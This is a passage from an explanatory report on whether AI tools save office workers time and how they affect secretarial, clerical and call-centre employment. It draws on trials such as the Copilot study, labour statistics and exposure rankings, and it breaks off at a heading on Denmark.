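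He has a second reason for thinking that this time is different. Earlier machines left some tasks undone, and people did them. People had to load raw material into the machine that made widgets, and arrange the calls for Boeing's video telephones. AI companies look for tasks that each model fails at, collect examples and train the next model on them. Early image generators, for example, drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and developers soon fixed the problem.

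Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He sells the technology and so has some reason to exaggerate its power, although few sellers would choose to promote a product by predicting mass unemployment. If he is right, the comparison with secretaries is misleading, but in a way that makes the loss of support jobs more likely, perhaps at a faster rate than before. The history would then offer no reassurance about where the workers go afterwards.

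In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment (Fortune, 2026). That doesn't refute Amodei, whose forecast runs to 2030 and who agreed in January that AI was probably not yet displacing jobs. But his forecast will look worse the longer unemployment goes without a material rise from AI.

Many economists and computer scientists expect companies to be slow to adopt AI. Tawil describes the obstacles: records scattered across incompatible systems, unsettled questions of liability, and work that people have to check in full even if the model is right 99 percent of the time. Factories took more than forty years to reorganise around electricity, and AT&T took even longer to replace its operators.

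That reasoning is more persuasive for a claims department than for a manager with an assistant. A manager could start typing his own letters without waiting for his company to reorganise, but he had to learn to type, and many older managers never did. A manager today can instruct an agent in ordinary English, which removes one of the main reasons why managers took decades to absorb their secretaries' work. The agent still needs access to his mailbox and calendar, though, which a careful company might refuse.

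Newport objects to comparing AI with industrial machinery at all. Several small-business owners told him in interviews that they used AI to build quick, rough programs that simplified parts of their operations. This reminded him of a summer job in high school, when he wrote programs to manage a consulting firm's timesheets and track its computer equipment. He says his programs didn't put any consultants out of work.

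Newport's programs handled timesheets and inventories, which are support work. The consultants were the principals, so the people with something to lose were whoever had kept the timesheets before, and Newport doesn't mention them. The businesses he visited may be too small to have had such clerks, in which case AI gave the owners help they could never have afforded. In a larger firm, the same programs could remove part of somebody's job.

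Some support jobs are still growing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of medical secretaries and administrative assistants to rise by 4 percent by 2034, because health care is expanding, and other secretarial jobs to keep declining. Displaced clerks could move into these medical jobs if growth continues and language models don't take over the booking and billing.

The age of today's secretaries will largely determine who is hurt as the occupation shrinks. Savage reports that 34 percent of American secretaries and administrative assistants are 55 or older, compared with 23 percent of all workers. If that group retires evenly over the next ten years, about 3.4 percent of today's secretaries and assistants will leave each year, while the occupation has shrunk by an average of 2.5 percent a year since 2004. Employers could therefore speed up the decline by not replacing people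 who retire, which would hurt those they would otherwise have hired.

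## Whether AI assistance saves office workers time

In Sassone's example office, a company that halves its support staff breaks even on cost if a tool makes support work 20 percent faster, which means the work takes a sixth fewer hours. It breaks even on output if the tool makes the work 35 percent faster, or about a quarter fewer hours. These savings must remain after subtracting the time people spend briefing the software and checking and correcting its work, and the time their colleagues spend reading any extra messages. Few studies measure all of this, and the largest ones tested tools that are now several generations old.

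### E-mail at 66 companies

The best evidence on ordinary office work comes from a randomised trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds a language model to Microsoft's e-mail, meeting and document programs. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. The firms gave Copilot to a randomly chosen half of the workers for six months, and Microsoft's software logged how long everyone spent in each program. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

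Before the trial, the average participant spent 11.7 hours a week on e-mail. Workers with Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours compared with those without it. They replied to as many conversations as before, just as promptly, so they were about 12 percent faster. Time in meetings did not change, although people used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else.

Many of the workers hardly used Copilot, and the typical one opened it in 39 percent of the weeks. Dillon and colleagues estimate that people who used it in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31 percent. This estimate assumes that the whole average saving came from these regular users, who seem to have been a little over a third of the group. If occasional users also saved time, the regular users saved less than 3.6 hours. In a November 2025 revision, Dillon and colleagues estimate that users saved two hours a week, which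 would make them about 21 percent faster on the same baseline.

Microsoft's method of measuring e-mail time may also exaggerate the saving. Its logs count a session from when someone opens a message until 15 minutes pass without them opening another. Someone who opens one message every ten minutes for three hours is therefore recorded as spending three hours on e-mail, though reading the same 18 messages in one go might take half an hour. Copilot users bunched their e-mail, so part of the 3.6-hour saving may come from doing the same work at different times of day. They still gained almost four hours a week of uninterrupted time, which is useful in itself.

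The results for documents are less certain. Regular users finished documents they wrote with colleagues about three days sooner than the average of twelve days, but documents they wrote alone took as long as before. These figures are days from start to finish, not hours of work, and people did not spend less time in Word.

The logs cover everything people do in the e-mail program, so the saving should already allow for time spent there reading and fixing Copilot's drafts. It leaves out questions typed into Copilot's separate chat window. Dillon and colleagues also could not see what the messages said, so a wrong or needlessly long reply counted the same as a good one.

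### What people say they save

Trials that ask people how much time they saved tend to find larger savings. In the UK government's trial, which gave Copilot to 20,000 staff, users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 5 percent of an eight-hour day. Microsoft has publicised this figure. The senior professionals in Sassone's diaries spent 24 percent of their time, or 115 minutes a day, on technical and administrative support work. If all 26 minutes came from that work, they would finish it in 89 minutes. That would make them 29 percent faster at it, enough to break even on cost but not on output.

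However, another British trial shows why such reports need checking. The Department for Business and Trade gave Copilot to about 1,000 staff in late 2024. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK* reports that users said they saved 1.3 hours on drafting a document and 0.7 hours on meeting notes, but took about 35 minutes longer on scheduling. The department also compared users with non-users on particular tasks. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that users analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately than non-users, although they had recorded possible time savings in their diaries. They made slides seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse and needed correcting. They wrote e-mails faster and better, but the time saved was minimal.

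The department found no evidence that the savings had made it more productive, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025). The result for scheduling is striking because arranging meetings is the task that executive secretaries kept longest. But that result may already be out of date, because software that can read several people's calendars and send the invitations itself has improved a great deal since 2024.

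The best-known case of people misjudging how AI affects their speed comes from programming. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomly allowed or forbade early-2025 AI tools on 246 tasks that 16 experienced developers did on their own projects. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) reports that the developers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 percent faster. A follow-up in 2026 became unreliable because developers refused to work without AI, which suggests that they now find it valuable but leaves no reliable comparison. Answering e-mail is very different from working on a million lines of code, but managers are probably no better at estimating how long they would have taken without help.

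Workers' own estimates of the time AI saves them can be small. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) is based on a survey of 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025, which asked about particular tasks rather than for one overall estimate. People who had used AI in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by 3.8 percent on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half of them reported almost no change.

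Suh and Oh report that administrative workers saved 1.9 percent of their working time, or 46 minutes a week. That figure probably includes people who don't use AI, since they say administrative and professional workers saved the most, and even professionals saved only 2.8 percent. Reported savings were largest for work such as coding, data analysis and drafting documents. A few tasks took longer with AI, including handling customers' complaints.

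Suh and Oh also asked how much work people did compared with before. The correlation between time saved and extra output was 0.008, practically zero. They conclude that workers mostly took the saved time as leisure during the working day. This is good for the workers, but a company that cut its support staff because its professionals had become faster would find that the professionals were already using the saved time for leisure.

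### Customer support

Customer support by online chat is easier to measure, because companies already record how long each chat takes and whether it solved the problem. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024; published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2025) studied 5,172 human agents who answered small businesses' questions about software. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines. An AI assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

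The company introduced the assistant gradually in late 2020 and early 2021 because only two people could run the training sessions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare agents who already had the assistant with agents who did not have it yet. With the assistant, agents solved 15 percent more problems per hour. The average chat had taken 43 minutes and became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled more chats at the same time.

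These figures include the time agents spent reading and correcting the suggestions, since that happened during the chat. Although agents worked faster, the share of problems solved rose slightly, from 82 percent, and customers were as satisfied as before. This is one of the few studies that measure both time and errors.

The gain varied widely around this average. Less skilled and less experienced agents solved about 30 percent more problems per hour with the assistant, and those with two months' experience who used it did as well as those with more than six months' experience who did not. The best agents gained little speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly. The developers had trained the model to favour the replies of top performers, so it mostly passed on to beginners what the best agents already knew.

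Customer support is back-office work in Sassone's sense, because the questions come from outside. If agents solve 15 percent more problems an hour and customers ask no more questions, the company needs 13 percent fewer agent hours, and managers don't have to take on any of the agents' work. The assistant used GPT-3, a model from 2020, so the result is weak evidence of how fast an agent could work with a current model, or whether the company would still need someone to approve each reply.

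### The time spent checking

An office worker who uses AI can always go faster by checking less. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who each need a one-page brief with figures from three companies' accounts. Writing the brief by hand takes 90 minutes. One analyst compares the model's draft with the accounts, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and sends it on unchecked after six minutes. The second analyst saved 28 minutes more, but somebody else now has to deal with two wrong figures. Skipping the check was worth it only if dealing with them, including the consequences of any decision based on the brief, takes less than 28 minutes.

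Lijo, an independent researcher, suggests that studies should report the extra errors alongside the time saved, and how long an error must take to fix before the tool no longer saves time overall. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors in every hundred tasks, it saves time overall as long as each error takes less than 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes to fix.

His model of checking also gives an idea of how much time better software could save. Suppose that a draft contains at most one error that matters, that finding it takes 5 minutes on average, that fixing it takes 10, and that an error nobody catches costs ten hours. Then checking is worthwhile if more than about 0.85 percent of drafts contain an error:

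threshold = time to find an error / (cost if missed − cost of fixing it) = 5 / (600 − 10) = 0.85%

When the error rate is above that threshold, the best checking time is 5 × ln(error rate / threshold) minutes. That is about 12 minutes for a model that gets one draft in ten wrong, and less than a minute for a model that gets one in a hundred wrong.

However, a manager rarely knows the error rate. To be 95 percent sure that it is below 0.85 percent, he would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. At twenty letters a day, this would take the Toronto manager about three and a half weeks. People come to trust a new secretary in roughly the same way, but an employer can replace the software with a new version at any time, and the manager would then have to start checking again.

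Underestimating how often AI makes mistakes can lead a reviewer to miss them. In an experiment by Lijo, one AI model reviewed briefs that another had drafted, each containing nine figures from company filings. When he told the reviewer that the drafts had a tenth of their real error rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and missed a wrong one in 22.5 percent of the briefs. When he gave it the true rate, it missed none. People may behave differently, but they too could check less when they expect fewer errors.

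Checking can also move outside working hours. Doctors used to write their notes during or between appointments, and software can now draft them from a recording of the conversation. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) reports that at early adopters, including a health system at the University of California, San Francisco, doctors spent more time after hours on patient records once they used AI, because they were checking its drafts. This is a second-hand account of a few case studies, and doctors who were already behind with their notes may have been the most eager to try the software. But a hospital that timed only the appointments would have missed the extra work.

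### Extra messages for everyone else

In *'Just looping you in'* (2026), Angus, an Australian professor of digital communication, expects AI to increase the amount of e-mail, as e-mail once increased office printing. He also thinks that polished messages are harder to sort because they all look important. This is a plausible argument rather than a measurement.

The Copilot trial did not show this effect, since users replied to about as many conversations as before. But it was a poor test because few participants had more than one or two close colleagues with Copilot. Most participants' inboxes would have changed little even if every Copilot user had written more.

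By a rough estimate, a rise of about half in the number of e-mails workers receive would cancel the average saving of 1.3 hours a week. Carroll (2026), in *The first royal email was sent 50 years ago today*, cites Microsoft's findings that the average worker receives 117 e-mails a day and that people spend less than 15 seconds on 85 percent of them. The saving comes to about 16 minutes a day, which 62 more messages would use up at 15 seconds each.

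Carroll also cites a survey by BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab, in which 40 percent of American desk workers said they had received "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but isn't, in the previous month. They said each piece took nearly two hours to deal with. If those people received one piece a month, workslop would take up an average of about 45 minutes per worker per month, while the Copilot trial's average saving is more than five and a half hours. Workslop would cancel that saving only if workers received an average of about three pieces a month. The two-hour figure may be too high because the survey relies on people's memory of work that annoyed them.

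The least favorable figures come from ActivTrak, which sells software that records what employees do on their computers. In its *2026 State of the Workplace* (2026), ActivTrak compared how 10,584 people spent their time in the 180 days before and the 180 days after they started using AI. Time spent on e-mail rose by 104 percent, and time on chat and messaging by 145 percent. No kind of work took less time. According to Fortune (2026), the increases ranged from 27 to 346 percent.

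It is hard to believe that AI caused these increases. If every kind of work took at least 27 percent longer, the average working day of 8 hours 44 minutes would grow to more than 11 hours. Yet ActivTrak also reports that the working day got nine minutes shorter between 2023 and 2025. The two figures cover different groups of people, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference. ActivTrak does not describe a comparison group of people who didn't adopt AI. Some of the 10,584 people may have been new employees, or may have started using AI because they got busier. The randomised trial, in which time spent on e-mail fell, is much better evidence of AI's effect, although it tested older tools.

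A 2026 article in Harvard Business Review, *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, argues more carefully that AI adds work. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan, of the business school at the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company with 200 employees. Ye spent eight months there, watching people work and interviewing more than 40 of them. In an interview with Counts, she said that employees took on tasks that someone else would once have done, sent requests to AI at lunch and in the evening, and worked on several things at once.

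The first of these habits is absorption, the same process that ended many secretaries' jobs, except that nobody had to cut the specialists first. Ye did not time anyone's work, and one young technology company may be unusually restless, so her study can't show how common this is or how many hours it adds. It does suggest why people might feel faster and still work longer, since AI could make each task quicker while they take on more tasks.

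### Whether the savings reach the break-even points

The table compares the measured speed-ups with the two break-even points. The percentages for e-mail follow from the hours that Dillon and colleagues report.

| Measurement | Tools from | Speed-up | Above 20%? | Above 35%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support, all agents | 2020–21 | 15% | No | No |
| Customer support, less skilled agents | 2020–21 | about 30% | Yes | No |
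| E-mail, everyone given Copilot | 2023–24 | 12% | No | No |
| E-mail, Copilot users (November 2025 estimate) | 2023–24 | about 21% | Just | No |
| E-mail, regular Copilot users (May 2025 estimate) | 2023–24 | 44% | Yes | Yes |
| Meetings, everyone given Copilot | 2023–24 | None | No | No |
| All work, Korean AI users | 2025 | 4% | No | No |
| Professional tasks with GPT-5, including expert review | 2025 | 12–39% | Partly | Partly |

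Only the highest estimate for e-mail, a 31 percent drop in the time regular users spent on it, clearly passes both break-even points, but those points apply to all support work, not just e-mail. If the tool saved no time on other tasks, e-mail would have to make up 55 percent of support work for the total to fall by a sixth, and 85 percent for it to fall by a quarter. A 55 percent share is possible in an office where people spend nearly 12 hours a week on e-mail, though much of that e-mail is professional work. An 85 percent share is very unlikely.

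The average gain in speed across all staff matters more to an employer than the gain among keen users. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that in most occupations and tasks where people use generative AI, fewer than half of the workers do so. If half of an office becomes 21 percent faster at its support work and the other half stays the same, the whole office becomes only about 9 percent faster.

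If Sassone's office halved its support staff after buying a tool that made all support work 12 percent faster, the average for e-mail in the Copilot trial, his equations show that professional output would fall by 12 percent and payroll by 8 percent. Each unit of work would cost about 5 percent more, even before paying for the software. On the evidence from 2023 and 2024, halving the support staff would have been a mistake for most offices.

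Newer models probably do better. The last row of the table comes from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, where the result for GPT-5 spans both break-even points. With GPT-5.4, experts would work more than twice as fast. If that held for support work, an office could halve its support staff and still produce more than before, unless demand for that work rose sharply.

GDPval covered professional tasks, and experts spent much of their time reviewing the AI's output. Support tasks may be easier to check. For example, it takes seconds to see whether a meeting is in the right week. The time savings on support tasks could therefore be larger, but someone would have to measure them.

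### Agents and assistants

Measurements of that kind seem to be missing for the tools that would matter most, agents that manage an inbox, a calendar or expense claims by themselves. The closest large trial, described in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), was in customer service. In August 2024 the online retailer Alibaba randomly chose 302 of 647 workers to supervise an AI agent while it answered customers. The other 345 answered every chat themselves. Alibaba paid for each chat the agent was able to take on, whether the agent or a person handled it.

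A worker on those terms earns more by supervising quickly, which may encourage the light checking that Lijo warns about. Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the day after the 17-day trial ended, so it probably decided to do so before anyone had finished analysing the data.

A trial nearer to office work was due to run for ten days in February 2026. According to its public registration, *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, researchers at Harvard Business School planned to compare agents that staff build with their own local knowledge, an agent built centrally, and ordinary Copilot at one large company. The trial should help show whether an agent built with knowledge of a particular office needs less briefing, but ten days is too short to show whether people stop checking the agent's work.

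Administrative assistants have taken up AI quickly. The American Society of Administrative Professionals reports in *The AI Conversation Is Missing Something About Administrative Professionals* that 76.9 percent of them now use it every day, nearly three times the share of two years earlier. They mainly use it to draft messages, summarise meetings, do research and automate repetitive tasks. More than half also said they had taken on work outside their job descriptions. The society sells training to assistants, and those who answer its surveys are probably keener on AI than most assistants, so the true share is likely lower.

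The survey covers how often assistants use AI but not how long their work takes. An assistant who drafts ten letters in the time five used to take is clearly faster, but whether her manager saves any time depends on how carefully he now has to read them and whether he could have asked the software for them himself.

Researchers have mostly ignored these workers. Beth Livingston of the University of Iowa searched hundreds of publications for research on technology and clerical work and rarely found more than a handful of studies a year on AI, according to Tippie College of Business' *Few studies have examined the impact of AI* (2026). Interest rose in the 1980s, when desktop computers arrived, and again during the pandemic, when people worked from home.

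The Copilot trial doesn't fill the gap. Its 7,137 participants had many different occupations, and Dillon and colleagues had to infer their roles from how they had used Microsoft's programs before the trial. That method would not reliably distinguish an executive's assistant from an executive who gets a lot of e-mail.

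## What has happened to support jobs since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and economists usually date the effect of generative AI on jobs from then. Four years later, support workers are near the top of most lists of those AI could affect. Their employment has mostly continued its slow decline. The clearest signs of something new are in call centres and among young people looking for a first job.

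### Exposure and the ability to find another job

The lists rank occupations by exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or speed up. The best-known scale for language models, by Eloundou and colleagues (2024), gives a task full weight if a model alone could halve the time it takes without making the result worse. A task gets half weight if this would also need software built around the model. If 8 of an assistant's 20 tasks pass the first test and 6 pass only the second, her job's exposure is (8 + 3) / 20, or 55 percent. This figure does not depend on whether her employer will buy the software, or whether it would then need fewer assistants.

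Other measures also rank clerical work as highly exposed to AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compared what about 900 occupations require with what current AI systems can do. For office and administrative support workers, the gap between the two has effectively closed, according to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026). OpenAI put 18 percent of jobs in its group with the highest near-term risk of automation, including data entry, bookkeeping and customer service. But Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) adds that unemployment had risen less among these workers than among those whose jobs seemed safest.

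The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now also ranks occupations by their exposure to AI, in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026). According to TechInformed, the Bureau combined three estimates of what AI could do with two records of what people use it for, and sorted occupations into four groups from low to very high exposure. Because the groups are relative, some occupations would count as very highly exposed even if AI were not much use to anyone.

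Losing a job is also much harder on some people than others. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) therefore added a measure of "adaptive capacity", meaning how well the workers in an occupation could cope with losing their jobs and find new ones. The measure combines their savings, their age, the population density of the places where they work, and how useful their skills would be in other occupations, especially growing ones.

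About 37.1 million American workers are in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI. Of these, 26.5 million have above-average prospects of adapting, including many software developers, lawyers and financial managers. But 6.1 million work in occupations that are also in the bottom quarter for capacity to adapt. Women make up 86 percent of this group, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). Four occupations account for nearly all of the 6.1 million: general office clerks (2.5 million), secretaries and administrative assistants (1.7 million), receptionists (965,000) and medical secretaries (831,000).

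Age is one reason these workers would find it hard to move. Manning and colleagues cite research showing that, among people who lost their jobs in the recession that began in 2007, those aged 55 to 64 were about 16 percentage points less likely to find work afterwards than those aged 35 to 44. Similarly, among the telephone operators whom AT&T replaced in the 1920s and 1930s, those over 25 were the most likely to stop working altogether.

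The 6.1 million figure is not a forecast of job losses. The Bureau has projected growth for medical secretaries, who make up about a seventh of the total. The index gives each occupation one score, so a 30-year-old clerk in Chicago gets the same score as a 60-year-old clerk in a small town with no other large employer. Manning and colleagues warn that their evidence on how people recover comes mostly from local job losses, when similar jobs still existed elsewhere. If AI reduced many kinds of office work at once, even people with savings and broad skills might struggle, as Amodei fears.

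### Why clerks rose to the top of one ranking

Some exposure scores are based on what people ask chatbots, which has the advantage of measuring how people use AI rather than how they could use it. But chatbot users don't represent the workforce as a whole. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) report that computer and mathematical workers hold 3.4 percent of American jobs but account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Food preparation workers hold 8.8 percent of jobs and account for 0.7 percent of conversations.

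Yin and Ogut recalculated one such score, by the economists Massenkoff and McCrory, using each occupation's share of employment instead of its share of conversations. The top of the list had included statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries, but after the change it was customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers. Office clerks rose 132 places, and statistical assistants fell 340.

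Secretaries are not among the top three occupations, but Yin told the New York Times that "the most affected jobs are secretaries, are routine clerks" (quoted in Slashdot's *Forget Coders. The Real AI Threat Is In the Back Office*). "Affected" is too strong, because the score measures how far AI could apply to a job, not what has happened to the people doing it.

The new method also seems to favour big occupations. If a score is weighted by employment, an occupation can move up the list because it employs a lot of people. That is probably why cashiers, of whom there are 3.1 million, are in the top three even though a language model is of little use at a till. The ranking is more useful to a government that wants to know where large numbers of exposed workers are than to a clerk who wants to know how exposed her own job is.

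Yin and Ogut then tested whether exposed workers had lost jobs, using 13.1 million census survey records from 2015 to 2024. With the original score, workers whose occupations were one standard deviation more exposed were 0.14 percentage points less likely to be employed after 2022. With the recalculated score, 93 percent of that effect disappeared, and the rest was too small to distinguish from zero. A score based on Microsoft Copilot, whose users are more like the workforce, kept more than half of its effect. The recalculation that moved clerks up the list therefore also weakened the evidence that exposure was causing people to lose their jobs, at least up to 2024.

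Asking an AI model to rate the tasks also has problems. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three leading models the same tasks and scale, and the average exposure differed 3.6-fold between models. Clerical work scores high by several methods, so its high ranking is probably right, but the exact percentage for any occupation means little.

### Secretaries and office clerks

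The number of American secretaries and administrative assistants fell by about 2.5 percent a year in the two decades to 2024. If AI had begun to replace them, the decline should have steepened after 2022.

A change like that would be hard to see. Suppose an occupation has 2 million workers and its rate of decline doubles from 2.5 to 5 percent a year. After three years it would have about 1.71 million workers instead of 1.85 million, a difference of 7 percent. The yearly figures come from a household survey, and for a single occupation they vary by more than that from year to year.

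General office clerks are a larger group than secretaries. According to FRED, the number working full-time fell from 959,000 in 2022 to 926,000 in 2023 and 905,000 in 2024, or nearly 3 percent a year, which is close to the old rate for secretaries. In 2025 it rose to 1,046,000. Employers are unlikely to have added 141,000 clerks in a year, so most of the jump probably comes from sampling error or from changes in how people described their jobs. The series does not show a collapse, but a moderate acceleration in the decline could easily go undetected.

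The unemployment rate for office and administrative support workers was 4.0 percent in June 2026, up from 3.6 percent a year earlier but still below the rate for all workers, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). This rate misses some of the people who matter most here. The survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a school leaver who would once have become a receptionist but cannot find a post does not count as an unemployed office worker. Neither does a 60-year-old secretary who loses her job and stops looking for another.

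Job advertisements look fairly normal too. *Women at the sharp end as AI takes over administrative roles*, a Financial Times story in the Irish Times, reports that postings for administrative assistants on the job site Indeed are 5.4 percent below their pre-pandemic level. That fall is, if anything, smaller than one might expect, though the story presents it as a sign of trouble. An occupation that shrinks by 2.5 percent a year loses 14 percent of its jobs in six years. Employers also advertise to replace people who retire, and many secretaries are near retirement.

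### What the government expects by 2035

In August 2026 the Bureau projected that office and administrative support would shrink by 4.0 percent between 2025 and 2035, the steepest fall among 22 occupational groups, while total employment would grow by 3.5 percent (Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026)). Office support would lose 752,100 jobs, and the Bureau gives automation and AI as reasons, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026).

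The figures for particular occupations come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines*. The last column, the average change per year, is calculated from the others.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Projected for 2035 | Change | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 2,666,000 | 2,524,100 | −5.3% | −0.5% |
| General office clerks | 2,600,000 | 2,443,700 | −6.0% | −0.6% |
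| Secretaries and administrative assistants (except legal, medical and executive) | 1,889,800 | 1,775,700 | −6.0% | −0.6% |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,532,400 | 1,446,800 | −5.6% | −0.6% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 947,500 | 931,600 | −1.7% | −0.2% |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 159,600 | 134,300 | −15.9% | −1.7% |
| Data entry keyers | 131,800 | 98,200 | −25.5% | −2.9% |
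| Word processors and typists | 40,400 | 26,500 | −34.4% | −4.1% |

Most of the declines in this table are surprisingly slow. The Bureau expects the number of secretaries to fall about a quarter as fast as it did between 2004 and 2024. At the old rate, there would be about 1.47 million secretaries in 2035, rather than the projected 1.78 million. Executive secretaries are expected to decline even more slowly, from 502,800 in 2024 to 494,900 in 2034, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, which uses the previous year's projections.

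The comparison is rough because the historical count comes from people describing their own jobs and includes executive, legal and medical secretaries, while the projections rely mostly on employers' reports. An assistant who starts calling herself an office manager leaves the first count but may stay in the second. Still, different definitions probably don't explain a fourfold difference.

There is a reasonable argument that job losses will slow, because the jobs that consisted mostly of typing have largely gone and the remaining work is more varied. The table fits this, since only typists and data entry keyers, who do little besides type, are expected to decline faster than secretaries did. However, the Bureau seems to have changed its forecast very little as AI improved. A year earlier it expected the whole group to lose 761,900 jobs, or 3.9 percent, over the ten years to 2034 (Bureau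 of Labor Statistics).

The Bureau's past forecasts are also a reason for caution. In 2006, for example, it did not foresee the fall in the number of bank tellers. Emily Rolen, lead economist for the Bureau's division of employment projections, told the Associated Press that over several rounds of projections, technology had been "limiting demand for employment" in office work (Associated Press' *A grim job outlook meets a scrappy workforce* (2026)). Her examples were word processing, transcription and scheduling software. A forecast based on their effects will be too optimistic if AI agents work differently.

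### Call centres

Call-centre staff do front-office work, dealing directly with customers. If a chatbot answers a customer's question, no manager has to take on that work, so a fall in call-centre employment is better evidence of a real saving in labour than a fall in secretarial employment would be.

Employment in call centres worldwide was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm. Employment was lower than a year earlier in only the last eight of Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

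If the last reading is from the middle of 2026, call-centre employment fell 5.3 percent in two and a half years. That is a little over 2 percent a year, slightly slower than the decline of secretaries. But call centres had been growing for more than a decade, so the change of direction is much clearer than any in the figures for secretaries. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to follow other office and administrative jobs closely. After ChatGPT appeared, it stalled or fell while other white-collar work kept growing, so a general slump in those countries is an unlikely explanation.

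The fall in support jobs is modest compared with what the software can do. Even an assistant based on GPT-3 made support agents about 15 percent faster, and current systems can handle many conversations without an agent. Either companies have been slow to use these systems, or cheaper support has led customers to ask for more of it.

Workers who lose these jobs often end up in worse ones. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, only 10.8 percent of call-centre workers who changed jobs moved into technical support, customer success, software or data, where median pay rises by 7 to 13 percent. Half of all job changers went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

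Evidence from the Philippines seems to contradict all this. Employment in its call-centre industry nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*, an article on the outsourcing trade site Outsource Accelerator that repeats a figure from Fortune. Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, also finds that the sector is still growing, although Sam Altman had predicted that customer support jobs would be "totally gone".

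The two sets of figures conflict less than they seem to. Doubling in nine years means growth of about 8 percent a year, and most of those years came before the worldwide peak. The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, by the industry association's count. That is an increase of about 3 percent, so growth has probably slowed a lot but not stopped.

Some of the growth may also be jobs relocated from other countries. Outsource Accelerator notes that large American companies cut thousands of support jobs at home during the same years. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that AI may make it easier to trade labour across borders by reducing language barriers. She compared it with an early translation tool on eBay, which raised exports by 17.5 percent. On this view, AI helps a Filipino worker serve an American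 customer, and an American worker loses a job as a result. But moving jobs between countries leaves the world total unchanged, so relocation can't explain why the total fell.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The largest recent dataset on AI and employment comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used it to follow a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees in total, from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the scale by Eloundou and colleagues, and compared workers of different ages.

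They found no sign of mass job losses. Employment in their sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths, while it grew by 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

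Firms had mostly stopped hiring young people for these jobs, and were not dismissing the ones they had. Young workers in exposed jobs were, if anything, less likely to leave their employers than before. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use Claude mostly to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they use it mostly to help with their own work.

This pattern fits the history of secretaries, whose numbers could fall by 2.5 percent a year without anyone losing a job. Something similar happened at telephone exchanges, where openings for young women disappeared while experienced operators kept the complicated calls. But the study provides little direct evidence about secretaries. A third of them are 55 or older, an age at which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no effect, and the case studies they highlight include software developers and customer service workers.

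The researchers call their results "early, descriptive indicators", not estimates of what AI caused. One reason for caution is that occupations more exposed to AI employ more graduates. When the researchers compared only occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from about 18 percentage points to 9. After they also allowed for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The reason is unclear. Something else may have gone wrong for graduates, or AI may affect their jobs because it is good at the things people learn at university.

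The gap is also wider in ADP's data than in national surveys. ADP's sample has few small firms and includes only firms that existed throughout the period, so it misses new companies.

### Denmark

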